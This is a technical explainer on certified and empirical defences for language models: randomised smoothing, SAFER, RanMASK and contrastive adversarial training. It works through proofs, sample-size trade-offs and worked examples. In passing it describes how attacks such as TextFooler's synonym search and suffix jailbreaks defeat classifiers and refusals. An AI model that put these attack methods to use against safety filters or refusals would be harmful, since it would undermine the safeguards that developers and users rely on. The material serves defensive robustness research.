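# Randomised smoothing and supervised contrastive adversarial learning as defences for language models

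## What the two defences are meant to stop

Randomised smoothing and supervised contrastive adversarial learning defend a language model against adversarial examples, which are texts that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model get them wrong. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) tested how well BERT, a widely used language model, could classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. It classified 91% of the original reviews correctly. When an attacker could replace words with synonyms, accuracy fell to 20.1%, well below the 50% or so expected from random guessing.

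The attack was TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). It ranks the words in a review by deleting each in turn and recording how much the model's score for the right label changes. Starting with the highest-ranked word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each, keeps those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence close to the original on an automatic measure of meaning, and stops when the model's label changes. It needs only the model's confidence scores for the texts it submits. In the paper's own test on IMDB reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words changed, or about 13 words in a review of average length.

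The changes look harmless. An older kind of network reversed its classification of a one-sentence review when "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances" and "totally" became "fully". On short reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% under attack. Human judges gave matching labels to the original and altered versions of a sample of short reviews 92% of the time, so the meaning may have changed in a few of the failures, but in far too few to explain the drop. Most of the drop comes from searching for which words to replace. When the program picked them at random and changed the same share of words, BERT still scored 68.3%.

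Swapping words for synonyms can change a model's label partly because of how the model represents text. It first turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. An encoder model such as BERT then combines the embeddings of the whole text into one vector, from which a small final layer computes the label. Synonyms tend to have embeddings that are close but not identical, so each swap moves the text's vector slightly. An attacker with many possible swaps can look for the few that together move it across the boundary between positive and negative.

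### Threat models and adaptive attacks

No defence can or should hold against every change, because some changes, such as rewriting a positive review as a complaint, should change the label. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is the exact set of changes the defender assumes an attacker can make to an input. Ye and colleagues define theirs with a table of synonyms. The attacker may replace any number of words in the text, even all of them, each with any of its listed synonyms. The robustness claim does not cover misspelling a word, inserting one or rephrasing a sentence.

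Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use the term more broadly, to include the attacker's goals and knowledge. Both need to be stated, whatever they are called. Someone trying to get malware past a filter, for example, only wants malicious programs to be classified as benign. Knowledge ranges from black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs, to white-box access, where the attacker has the model's parameters. There is some disagreement about whether to limit the attacker's computation too. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes computation in the description, because limiting it makes tests more like real attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) rejects artificial limits, on the grounds that a defence that takes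 ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

The defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each query meet both conditions, so randomised smoothing can keep the ones it uses secret.

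An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Running older attack programs against a newer defence does not count, because their designers tuned them to other targets. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for models that predict how an environment will develop, holds that testing only a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows that defence.

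### Keeping a label and keeping a refusal

A review classifier has to keep its label when the wording changes, and a chat model has to keep refusing the requests its developers trained it to turn down. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the chat model to produce the refused content anyway. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied both settings with attacks that append a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) to the input, and had to measure the two differently.

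They measured robustness by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. For a classifier, this means counting the texts that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it. No simple program can tell a refusal from an answer, so for the chat models they had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each reply answered the harmful question. They counted only questions that the chat model had refused before the attack. The measured robustness of a chat model therefore depends partly on how well GPT-4o judges the replies.

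The threat model is also harder to define when the attacker is seeking forbidden instructions, because they can phrase the request however they like. An attacker who tampers with a review keeps the changes small so that human readers will understand it the same way as before.

Increasing model size has not eliminated either problem. On IMDB, one of Howe and colleagues' suffix attacks succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. But on spam detection, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. They conclude that size alone does not guarantee robustness, and note that even frontier models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks.

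### Empirical and certified defences

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sorts defences into two kinds. An empirical defence has withstood the attacks tried on it. A certified defence guarantees, for a given input, that no change within the threat model alters the answer.

Empirical defences have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted in 2018, and circumvented seven. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more, even though the designers of those defences had attempted adaptive attacks of their own. Testing of chat models is often weaker still. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a common practice of reusing a fixed collection of known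 jailbreak prompts.

More testing cannot close the gap because there are too many versions of a text to check. If only 20 words of a review have synonyms, with four each, there are 5 to the power of 20 possible versions, or about 95 trillion. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, give this rapid growth in combinations as the reason for certification, which puts a bound on the worst case without checking every version. The bound holds however much computing the attacker uses, so the dispute over budgets does not affect it.

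The bound is usually conservative. Most practical methods may fail to certify an input, such as a review, even when no successful attack on it exists.

### One hundred reviews

This example uses 100 invented film reviews, one model, and one threat model in which the attacker may replace any word with an entry from a fixed synonym table.

| What the defender counts | Reviews out of 100 |
|---|---|
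| Correct with no attack | 92 |
| Still correct under attack A | 70 |
| Still correct under attack A and under a stronger attack B | 62 |
| Correct, with a guarantee that no permitted swap changes the label | 55 |

Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test inputs that the model classifies correctly, is 92%. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. This falls from 70% to 62% when the defender also tries attack B, although the model is the same in both rows. Certified accuracy, the share the model classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within the threat model alters the answer, is 55%.

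Some attack C might bring the 62 down further, but it cannot bring it below 55. The guarantee for each of the 55 certified reviews covers every version that the synonym table permits, including whatever attack C produces, so the model still labels all 55 correctly. Certified accuracy can therefore never exceed robust accuracy under any attack in the same threat model. The other seven of the 62 are undecided, because either there is an attack that nobody has found or the method of proof was too weak to cover them.

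An attack result can contradict a guarantee of accuracy only if both apply to the same model, test reviews and threat model. An attack that misspells words could lower accuracy to 40% without contradicting a guarantee that doesn't cover misspellings. Randomised smoothing bases its guarantee on a sample of votes, so each certificate also has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

Accuracy figures can also mislead when their denominators differ. *S-GBT* (2026), which proposes a certified defence against word substitution, computes accuracy under attack only over texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. By that convention, the 62 texts still classified correctly under attack give an accuracy of 62 out of 92, or 67%, which should not be compared with a certified accuracy of 55 out of 100. The attack success rate, as Howe and colleagues count it for classifiers, would be 30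 out of 92, or 33%.

Ye and colleagues apply the inequality to a smoothed version of BERT. Its certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%, from which they infer that its accuracy under TextFooler must be at least that high. The inference is sound as long as TextFooler picks its substitutes from their synonym table. The original program uses its own synonym test and threshold, and the guarantee would not cover a swap that passes that test but is missing from the table.

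### The two defences

Randomised smoothing changes how one queries a model. For each incoming text, a program makes many randomly altered copies, runs the ordinary model, called the base classifier, on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. This whole procedure is called the smoothed classifier. It abstains, or declines to answer, when the vote is too close to call statistically. *CluCERT* (2025) applies the idea to large language models, making the copies by replacing random words with others of similar meaning.

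A vote can support a guarantee because a small change to the text affects only some of the copies. If each copy hides a random nine-tenths of the words, a single swapped word is visible in one copy out of ten. The swap can therefore shift at most 10% of the expected vote, and an answer with 80% support keeps its majority. The certified radius is the largest change, in a stated distance such as the number of swapped words, for which the answer is guaranteed to stay the same. Cohen and colleagues worked with images and added Gaussian noise, random shifts to every pixel that are together much larger than the attacker's changes they guard against. With this noise, the radius grows with the strength of the noise and the winner's lead. Words have no pixel values to shift, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), which applies smoothing to chat,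 treats this as the basic obstacle to using the method for language. Smoothing also requires many runs of the model for every text, where ordinary use takes one.

Supervised contrastive adversarial learning changes how a model is trained but not how it is queried. In *Simple Contrastive Representation Adversarial Learning for NLP Tasks*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) build on adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to raise the model's loss (its measure of error). They shift the embeddings of each training text slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pass both the clean and the attacked version through the encoder. A contrastive loss then pulls the vectors of the two versions together, as a positive pair, and pushes the vectors of other texts, the negatives, away. If the encoder gives an attacked text nearly the same vector as the original, the final layer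 should give it the same label, but the method produces no certificate that it will. Miao and colleagues report strong results on several adversarial test sets, although the method trains on small shifts of embeddings rather than the word swaps that an attacker makes.

The two methods arose separately. Smoothing came out of work on certified image classifiers, while Miao and colleagues combined adversarial training with contrastive learning, a technique for getting useful representations out of a model. The two can be used together, because the guarantee that Cohen and colleagues prove assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can therefore be built on a contrastively trained encoder. *RUSH* (2022) combined contrastive pre-training with smoothing for images and reported much better resistance to gradient-based attacks, with little loss of standard accuracy. In such a combination, the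 guarantee comes from the vote, and training can enlarge it only by making the base classifier more consistent on the altered copies. Experiments are needed to show whether training on shifted embeddings does this for copies with missing or exchanged words.

### What a builder has to decide

The builder of a defence first specifies the threat model, since every later number refers to it. For smoothing, the builder then chooses how many randomly edited copies of the input to use in the vote and how much statistical confidence to require before issuing a guarantee. The next choice is how to make the random edits, which determines what kinds of attack the guarantee can cover. For a chat model, the builder must also define what counts as a refusal.

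Contrastive training involves other choices, including how to produce the attacked version of each training text and how much weight to give the contrastive loss. Because it provides no certificate, the builder must also choose which attacks to run against the finished encoder. With either defence, the builder must decide how much clean accuracy to give up. In a 2025 presentation for the US standards institute NIST, Apostol Vassilev listed accuracy and adversarial robustness among the pairs of goals that no system can maximise together, and left each organisation to set its priorities according to its intended use. Someone then has to test the robustness claim, preferably someone motivated to break it.

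## Computing a guarantee from noisy predictions

The smoothing methods for text derive from a theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved for images. The theorem converts the result of a vote over noisy copies of an input into a certified radius.

Write f for the base classifier and x for the input, an image stored as a list of numbers. The noise, ε, is a random number for each entry of x, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f is most likely to give a noisy copy:

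g(x) = the label c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest

The builder chooses σ once and uses it for every input. The probability P is over all possible noise, so nobody can compute g exactly when f is a neural network. It is easiest to prove the theorem as if the probabilities were known, then work out how to estimate them.

### The certified radius

Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability pA, and the runner-up label B with probability pB. Then g returns A for x and for every altered input x + δ, provided that the length of δ is less than

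R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here δ is the attacker's change, with one number per entry of x, and ‖δ‖ is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to the corresponding z. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and the value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

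If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could move one value from 0 to 1, or shift 1,000 values by about 0.03 each.

With only two labels, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Doubling σ would double the radius if pA stayed the same, but pA usually falls because noisier copies are harder to classify.

### The two-class proof

For a fixed change δ, the noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud shifted by δ. All we know about f is that it gives label A to a share pA of the original cloud. The proof derives the smallest share of the shifted cloud that any classifier consistent with this fact could label A.

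The worst-case classifier assigns A to a region that holds pA of the original cloud and as little as possible of the moved one. This region is made up of the points where the ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original's is lowest. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst-case classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and it assigns A to everything behind the boundary and B to everything in front. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test for telling two distributions apart.

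What remains is a calculation along one line. For the region behind the boundary to hold exactly pA of the original cloud, the boundary has to lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) in front of x. Moving the cloud forward by ‖δ‖ brings its centre that much closer to the boundary, and A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

The worst-case classifier's share of the vote for A is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the radius. Every other classifier with the same vote at the original input keeps at least this share for A, so f does too, regardless of its internal structure.

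If σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the worst-case boundary is 0.64 away. A change of length 0.3 can reduce A's share to about 75%, but reducing it to 50% takes a change of at least 0.64.

With more than two labels, the same argument shows that a rival label's share after the move is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this bound equal to A's worst-case share and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula, including the factor of one half.

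### Why the bound is tight and ignores the network

The bound is tight, so a method can certify a larger radius only if it uses information about f beyond the vote. For any change longer than R, the linear classifier in the proof fits the observed probabilities and still loses its majority.

A particular network can be robust well beyond R. Cohen and colleagues construct a small example in which the smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input, yet the theorem certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero. If the base classifier is linear with two labels, however, there is always a successful attack just outside the radius.

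The proof covers every possible function f, so it needs no facts about the network's weights or layers. The builder only needs to run f on noisy copies of the input, and f may itself be random. Many of the certified defences available in 2019 traced bounds through a network layer by layer. Unlike those defences, smoothing was feasible for networks large enough to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

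The size of pA does depend on the network. A network trained only on clean images may label the noisy copies badly, which makes the vote close and the radius small or zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with the same noise added.

### The earlier bounds

Others had already voted over noisy copies of an input, but without a proof. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) supplied the first guarantee in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a theory of adding noise to a database so that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any output. The PixelDP method applies the same inequalities to changes in an input. If a small change to an image can multiply each label's probability by only a limited factor, plus a small extra term, a label with a large enough lead remains the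 most probable.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2018) got a larger radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* by using Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Both guarantees are correct but loose, because they allow for losses that are impossible for any classifier with the observed vote.

Cohen and colleagues restate both earlier guarantees in their own notation. For the same classifier and the same votes, with two labels, σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the differential-privacy formula gives a radius of about 0.20, the Rényi formula about 0.52, and the tight bound 0.64. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, but it rates the worst-case analysis as the best performing of these approaches.

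### From votes to a certificate

A builder has to estimate pA from a finite number of runs. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps.

1. Make a small number of noisy copies, run the base classifier on them, and take the most frequent label as the candidate. They used 100 copies.
2. Set those votes aside. Make n fresh noisy copies and count how many, k, get the candidate label. They used n = 100,000.
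3. From k, n and a chosen error rate α, compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's true probability.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(bound).

The fourth step assumes that every vote the candidate might not get goes to a single rival. Under this assumption, the guarantee remains valid for any number of labels. The assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly, since Cohen and colleagues found that most of the leftover votes usually go to one runner-up.

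The third step usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the candidate got k out of n votes, the bound is the highest true probability at which the chance of getting k or more votes is at most α. Statistical software computes it in one call, but many routines return a two-sided interval and split the error between its ends, so Cohen and colleagues pass 2α to theirs. Passing α would be safe but would give a slightly smaller radius.

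These steps also work when the noise is not Gaussian. Voráček points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) that the estimation problem is the same wherever smoothing relies on sampled votes, including in defences against changes to letters or words. Only the formula that turns the bound into a radius changes.

#### Why the candidate needs its own sample

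A label that wins a vote has probably received a slightly larger share of the votes than its true probability. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, for example, the face that comes up more often does so about 54 times on average. Using the same tosses both to choose that face and to estimate its probability therefore tends to give an overestimate.

With α set at 0.1%, a label needs at least 66 of 100 votes for its lower bound to exceed one half. If two labels are almost exactly tied, the chance that a particular one gets that many is about 0.09%, which is within the permitted error. But if the builder uses the same votes to choose the candidate label, either label can trigger a false certificate, and the chance doubles to about 0.18%.

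*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) gives the general rule that either what is being certified must be fixed independently of the samples, or the bounds must hold for all candidates simultaneously. With two labels, computing the bound at α/2 would be enough. A builder who wants to certify only one label can name it in advance and skip the first sample. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (fingerprints for recognising copies of an image), keeps the two samples separate.

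#### What the error rate covers

The α of 0.001 is the largest chance, for any one input, that the defender's random noise draws produce a false certificate. It is not the chance that an attack changes g's answer, which is zero within the radius if the certificate is true.

A test on 10,000 inputs will produce up to about ten false certificates on average, and the procedure does not identify them. The share of certified inputs in a test therefore only approximates certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that turns this share into a lower bound. It lowers the figure by about one percentage point for 500 test inputs, with α = 0.001 and the same error rate for the correction itself.

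The builder also cannot draw another sample and test again after a disappointing result, unless the procedure allowed for it from the start. In Voráček's terms, the first test has used up the failure budget, and a second test adds its own chance of error.

#### Answering without a certificate

A deployed system may need only g's answer, which takes far fewer runs. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure compares the two most frequent labels and abstains if fair coin flips could plausibly produce as large a gap between their counts. With α = 0.001 on ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, most abstentions were on images that g would have classified wrongly.

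The theorem guarantees that A keeps its majority anywhere inside the radius, but near the edge that majority may be very small. An attacker who finds a change that leaves A with only a small majority cannot make g switch labels, but can make the finite vote so close that the system abstains most of the time. If that is unacceptable, the builder can certify a smaller radius, within which A keeps a lead of, say, ten points.

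### A worked example

Let σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and suppose that all n copies in the second sample get the candidate label. If each copy gets this label with probability p, the chance that all n do is p^n. Setting p^n equal to α gives a lower bound on p of α^(1/n).

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
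| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

These are the largest radii the procedure can return for each n, however robust the classifier is. A classifier that gave the same label to every possible input would have an infinite true radius, but the procedure would still return 0.75 from 100 votes. Going from 1,000 votes to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and multiplies the radius by about 1.55. This limit is why plots of certified accuracy against radius tend to decline gradually and then drop to zero.

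Most votes are not unanimous. If about 93% of 1,000 copies get the candidate label, the lower bound is roughly 0.9, and R = 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. With more copies and the same 93% support, the bound would approach 0.93 and the radius would approach 0.74, but neither would exceed those values.

### Mistakes in using the theorem

Treating the vote share as the probability overstates the radius that can be certified. If 90 of 100 copies get label A, putting 0.9 straight into the formula gives a radius of 0.64. The lower confidence bound for 90 out of 100 is only about 0.78, which gives 0.38. The smaller radius allows for luck in the sampling, and without that allowance the certificate has no stated error rate. The mistake is obvious when the vote is unanimous, because a share of 1 gives an infinite radius.

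The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base classifier f. Suppose f labels everything A except for a tiny region around one altered input, which it labels B. Hardly any noisy copies land in that region, so the vote is still overwhelmingly for A and the certificate is correct. But a single call to f on that input returns B. If a team computes certificates in testing and then deploys f alone to save time, the deployed system has no guarantee. To keep the guarantee, it has to add the noise and take the vote as well.

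Counting abstentions as correct inflates certified accuracy. Suppose that out of 1,000 test inputs, the procedure certifies 600 with the right label and a large enough radius, abstains on 150, and gives the other 250 a wrong label or too small a radius. Cohen and colleagues would put certified accuracy at 60%. Counting the abstentions as correct raises it to 75%, and leaving them out of the denominator raises it to 71%. If abstentions counted as correct, a classifier that always abstained would score 100%. Abstaining may well be right when a person can check the input, but the abstention rate should be reported separately.

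### Getting by with fewer samples

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. Running a large language model that many times per input is impractical, so much of the later work tries to reduce the number of runs.

A certificate computed from fewer noisy copies still has an error rate of α, but the radius is smaller or the classifier abstains more often. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured how much the radius shrinks in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, using the image classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had released. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.501 with 10,000 copies, 0.430 with 1,000 and 0.276 with 100. Using a tenth of the copies reduced the radius by 14%, and using a hundredth reduced it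 by 45%.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, derive a rule for predicting the loss. With n copies, the average radius is roughly this share of what unlimited sampling would give:

1 − 1.64z/√n

The value of z depends on α and is about 3.29 when α is 0.001. The rule predicts 46% of the full radius with 100 copies, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000.

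They tested it on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, by adding noise to the image that accompanied a harmful request and having a second model judge each reply. Using 100 noisy copies of the image gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 copies and about half the radius from 10,000. Averaged over radii, certified accuracy was around 10% lower than with 1,000 copies and around 15% lower than with 10,000. Computing time fell by more, from 38 seconds for 1,000 copies to 2.8 seconds for 100 on four data-centre graphics cards. Some of this saving comes from running copies in parallel, which they note may not be possible on a server already busy with other users' requests.

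The abstract describes savings of two to three orders of magnitude "with minimal loss". That description is generous for a hundredfold saving that halves the radius, although half the radius may be enough for some applications.

The rule also depends on several assumptions:

- Nearly all inputs have a true pA of at least 0.7. The 2024 analysis had derived the same constant for inputs above 0.8. The rule fails on close votes. If pA is 0.6, then 10,000 copies give a small radius, while 100 copies typically give a lower bound below one half and no certificate at all.
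- The count of votes is close enough to Gaussian for a standard approximation to hold. This is fine for planning how many copies to buy, but the certificate itself should still come from the exact bound.
- The noise is Gaussian and applies only to the image. The constant 1.64 comes from the shape of Φ⁻¹, so it does not carry over to text methods with a different radius formula.
- The judge's error rate is below one half, and it is equally likely to err in either direction. The second part matters more than it may seem. A judge that passes some harmful replies as harmless, but never does the opposite, inflates the vote for "harmless", and the proof no longer applies.

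The certification algorithm printed in both papers uses the same sample to choose the label and to bound its probability, which affects the stated error rate. The effect is small when the vote is lopsided, as it mostly is under the papers' assumptions, but anyone who copies the algorithm should restore the separate first sample for choosing the label.

Stopping early can also reduce the number of votes needed. Often the builder only wants to know whether an input is robust at one chosen radius, and a few hundred votes may be enough to tell. Checking the ordinary bound after every vote and stopping when it looks good would break the guarantee, for the same reason that retesting does. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously throughout the sampling, with total error α. One construction recomputes the bound only when the number of votes reaches a power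 of two, and allots α/2 of the error to the first check, α/6 to the next, then α/12, and so on. The total never exceeds α, however long the sampling runs.

On CIFAR-10, Voráček's best version needed an average of 531 votes to decide whether an image was robust at radius 0.5, and 2,130 at radius 2. An earlier scheme, which tried a few fixed sample sizes in turn and split α equally among them, needed 1,976 and 4,623. The reduction comes from inputs that are clearly robust or clearly not robust at the chosen radius. An input whose true radius is very close to the chosen one can still need an enormous number of votes.

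In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) instead choose a sample size for each input. They report certifying images more than three times faster, with a loss of at most 0.05 in radius. Voráček regards their way of controlling that loss as a heuristic and notes that a confidence sequence could control it with a guarantee.

These methods reduce the number of runs, but as *RRISE* (2026) observes, they all still run the base model on noisy inputs when a new input arrives. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of that sampling with a calculation on the model's output probabilities. It reports cutting the computation per image nearly tenfold while keeping a formal guarantee, without first training the model on noise. The results are for image classifiers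 and Euclidean distance, so anyone working with text would still need a different way to calculate the effect of the noise.

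## Choosing the random edits for text

The certified radius of Cohen and colleagues is a straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Words have no built-in distance between them, and *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the first obstacle to smoothing a text classifier.

One way around this is to add Gaussian noise to the embeddings. The theorem then holds, but its guarantee is about distances between embeddings, so we still have to work out which word changes it covers. Suppose the certified radius is 1, and three words in a review each have a synonym whose embedding is 0.6 away. Swapping two of them moves the text by 0.85 (the square root of 0.6² + 0.6²), which is inside the radius. Swapping all three moves it by 1.04, which is outside. A single replacement 3 units away is also outside, even if it looks harmless to a reader. Inserting a word shifts every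 later word by one place, so it can change most of the sequence of embeddings at once.

The alternative is to edit the words themselves at random. The guarantee then comes from the chance that the random edit removes the attacker's change, leaving a copy that the original text could also have produced. The base classifier gives such a copy the same label whichever text it came from.

The builder therefore has to choose a random edit that can undo every change in the threat model. Replacing words with synonyms, for example, can undo a synonym swap but can't remove an inserted word. The methods below have simple formulas for the worst case. For other kinds of random edit, the builder can often compute the worst case by solving a knapsack problem.

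### Replacing words with synonyms

Ye and colleagues' method, SAFER, defends against an attacker who swaps words using a known synonym table. Each word has a synonym set, which contains the words the attacker may replace it with, and a perturbation set, which contains the words the defender draws from. To make a copy of a text, the program replaces every word with one drawn uniformly at random from its perturbation set.

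If the attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the program draws from the synonym's perturbation set instead. Suppose the two sets are the same size and share 95% of their members. Then 95% of the time, the program draws a word that it was equally likely to draw for the original. The overlap q of a word is the smallest share of members that its set has in common with the set of any of its synonyms.

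The program draws for each word independently, so the chance that every draw lands in the common part is at least the product of the overlaps. An attacker who changes R words can therefore change any label's share of the vote by at most

q_X = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R

where q₁ to q_R are the R smallest overlaps in the text. In the worst case, the leading label loses q_X and the runner-up gains q_X. The text therefore gets a certificate if the gap between their vote shares is more than 2q_X, after allowing for sampling error. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the model than its vote.

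With 95% overlap for every word, three changes give q_X = 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143, so the gap has to be above 0.285. Thirteen changes need a gap above 0.973. Twenty would need a gap above 1.28, which is impossible because a gap can't exceed 1.

#### How whole reviews get certificates

SAFER can certify a film review of more than 200 words in which the attacker may change every word, despite the limit of thirteen words, because words with full overlap don't count towards that limit.

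Ye and colleagues call two words connected if a chain of synonyms links them. If "film" is a synonym of "movie" and "movie" is a synonym of "picture", then "film" and "picture" are connected even if the table doesn't list them as synonyms. A word's perturbation set consists of its connected words. If there are more than 100, the program keeps the 100 whose word vectors are most similar to the original's.

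When a connected group fits within the limit, every word in it has the whole group as its perturbation set. The program then draws from the same list whichever member of the group the attacker chose. The overlap is 1, so the swap doesn't change the expected vote, and the attacker can swap any number of such words without affecting the certificate. Only words from groups larger than the limit weaken the certificate. Raising the limit gives more words full overlap, but it also makes the random edits change the text more, which eventually lowers clean accuracy.

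#### Certified accuracy

Ye and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who could change every word. They compared it with two methods based on interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of possible values at each layer of a network when the input embeddings vary within given limits.

| Model and method | IMDB | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, best interval-bound method | 79.74% | 14.00% |
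| Convolutional network, SAFER | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| BERT, SAFER | 87.35% | not reported |

On the same kind of network, SAFER's lead on IMDB is only 1.4 percentage points. Most of the rise to 87.35% comes from using BERT, which the interval-bound methods couldn't handle. On the Amazon reviews, even SAFER failed to certify a correct prediction for about three quarters of the test texts.

The certificates also depend on the defender knowing the attacker's synonyms. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that this is unrealistic. BERT-Attack, for example, uses a language model to generate replacements that suit the sentence, so no fixed table lists them all.

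Ye and colleagues suggest adding a token for unknown words to every synonym set, though they call this naive. Under their own rule for building perturbation sets, this token would connect every word to every other, so the small groups that give full overlap would disappear.

### Masking words

RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues, avoids the synonym table by replacing randomly chosen words in each copy with a mask token. They adapted it from a defence by Levine and Feizi that hides pixels in an image. BERT and similar models are well suited to be the base classifier because their original training consisted largely of guessing masked words. Zeng and colleagues train them further on masked texts from the task.

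If a mask hides every altered word, the attacked text and the original become identical under that mask, whether the attacker used a listed synonym, an unlisted one or a misspelling.

Take a text of 50 words, of which each copy keeps 5, and an attacker who alters 5. The first word that the program keeps is unaltered with probability 45/50. Given that, the second is unaltered with probability 44/49, and so on. The chance that no altered word survives the mask is

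45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 × 42/47 × 41/46 = 0.577

If a text has h words, the attacker alters d of them and each copy keeps k at random, the chance that a copy contains no altered words is C(h − d, k) / C(h, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Zeng and colleagues write Δ for one minus this chance, which is the probability that a copy contains at least one altered word. In the example, Δ is 0.423.

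In the worst case, all the votes from copies that show an altered word originally went to the leading label, and the attacker changes all of those votes. The label then keeps its majority only if its original share is above 0.5 + 0.423 = 0.923. Six altered words would require a share above 0.987, and seven would require a share above 1, which is impossible.

The worst-case bound can certify a prediction against even one changed word only if more than half the words in each copy are masked. If each copy keeps half the words, a single altered word is visible in half the copies, which could reduce even a unanimous vote to a tie.

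Masking many words is a problem when the label depends on one word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text with a single positive word, "love", among neutral ones. If the program hides more than half the words, it hides "love" in most copies, and the smoothed classifier may well get the label wrong. But such a text shouldn't have a guarantee against arbitrary changes to one word, since changing "love" to "hate" should change the label. A guarantee from masking covers harmless and meaningful replacements alike, which may be more robustness than the defender wants.

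#### Sharpening the bound with β

The worst-case bound assumes that the leading label wins every copy in which an altered word is visible. Usually it wins only some of them, and the attacker can't take away votes that the label never had. Zeng and colleagues therefore define β as the share of these copies, made from the original text, that vote for the leading label. The most it can lose is βΔ, so the certificate requires

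vote share − βΔ > 0.5

This inequality holds if β is the true value for the words the attacker changes. The defender doesn't know which words those are, and an attacker will look for the ones that contribute most to the vote, so a guarantee has to cover the set of altered words with the largest β.

Zeng and colleagues instead estimate β by picking sets of words at random and averaging the results. They find the average is almost identical to the ordinary vote share, and use the vote share in place of β in their experiments. This lowers the vote needed for a certificate, as the 50-word example shows.

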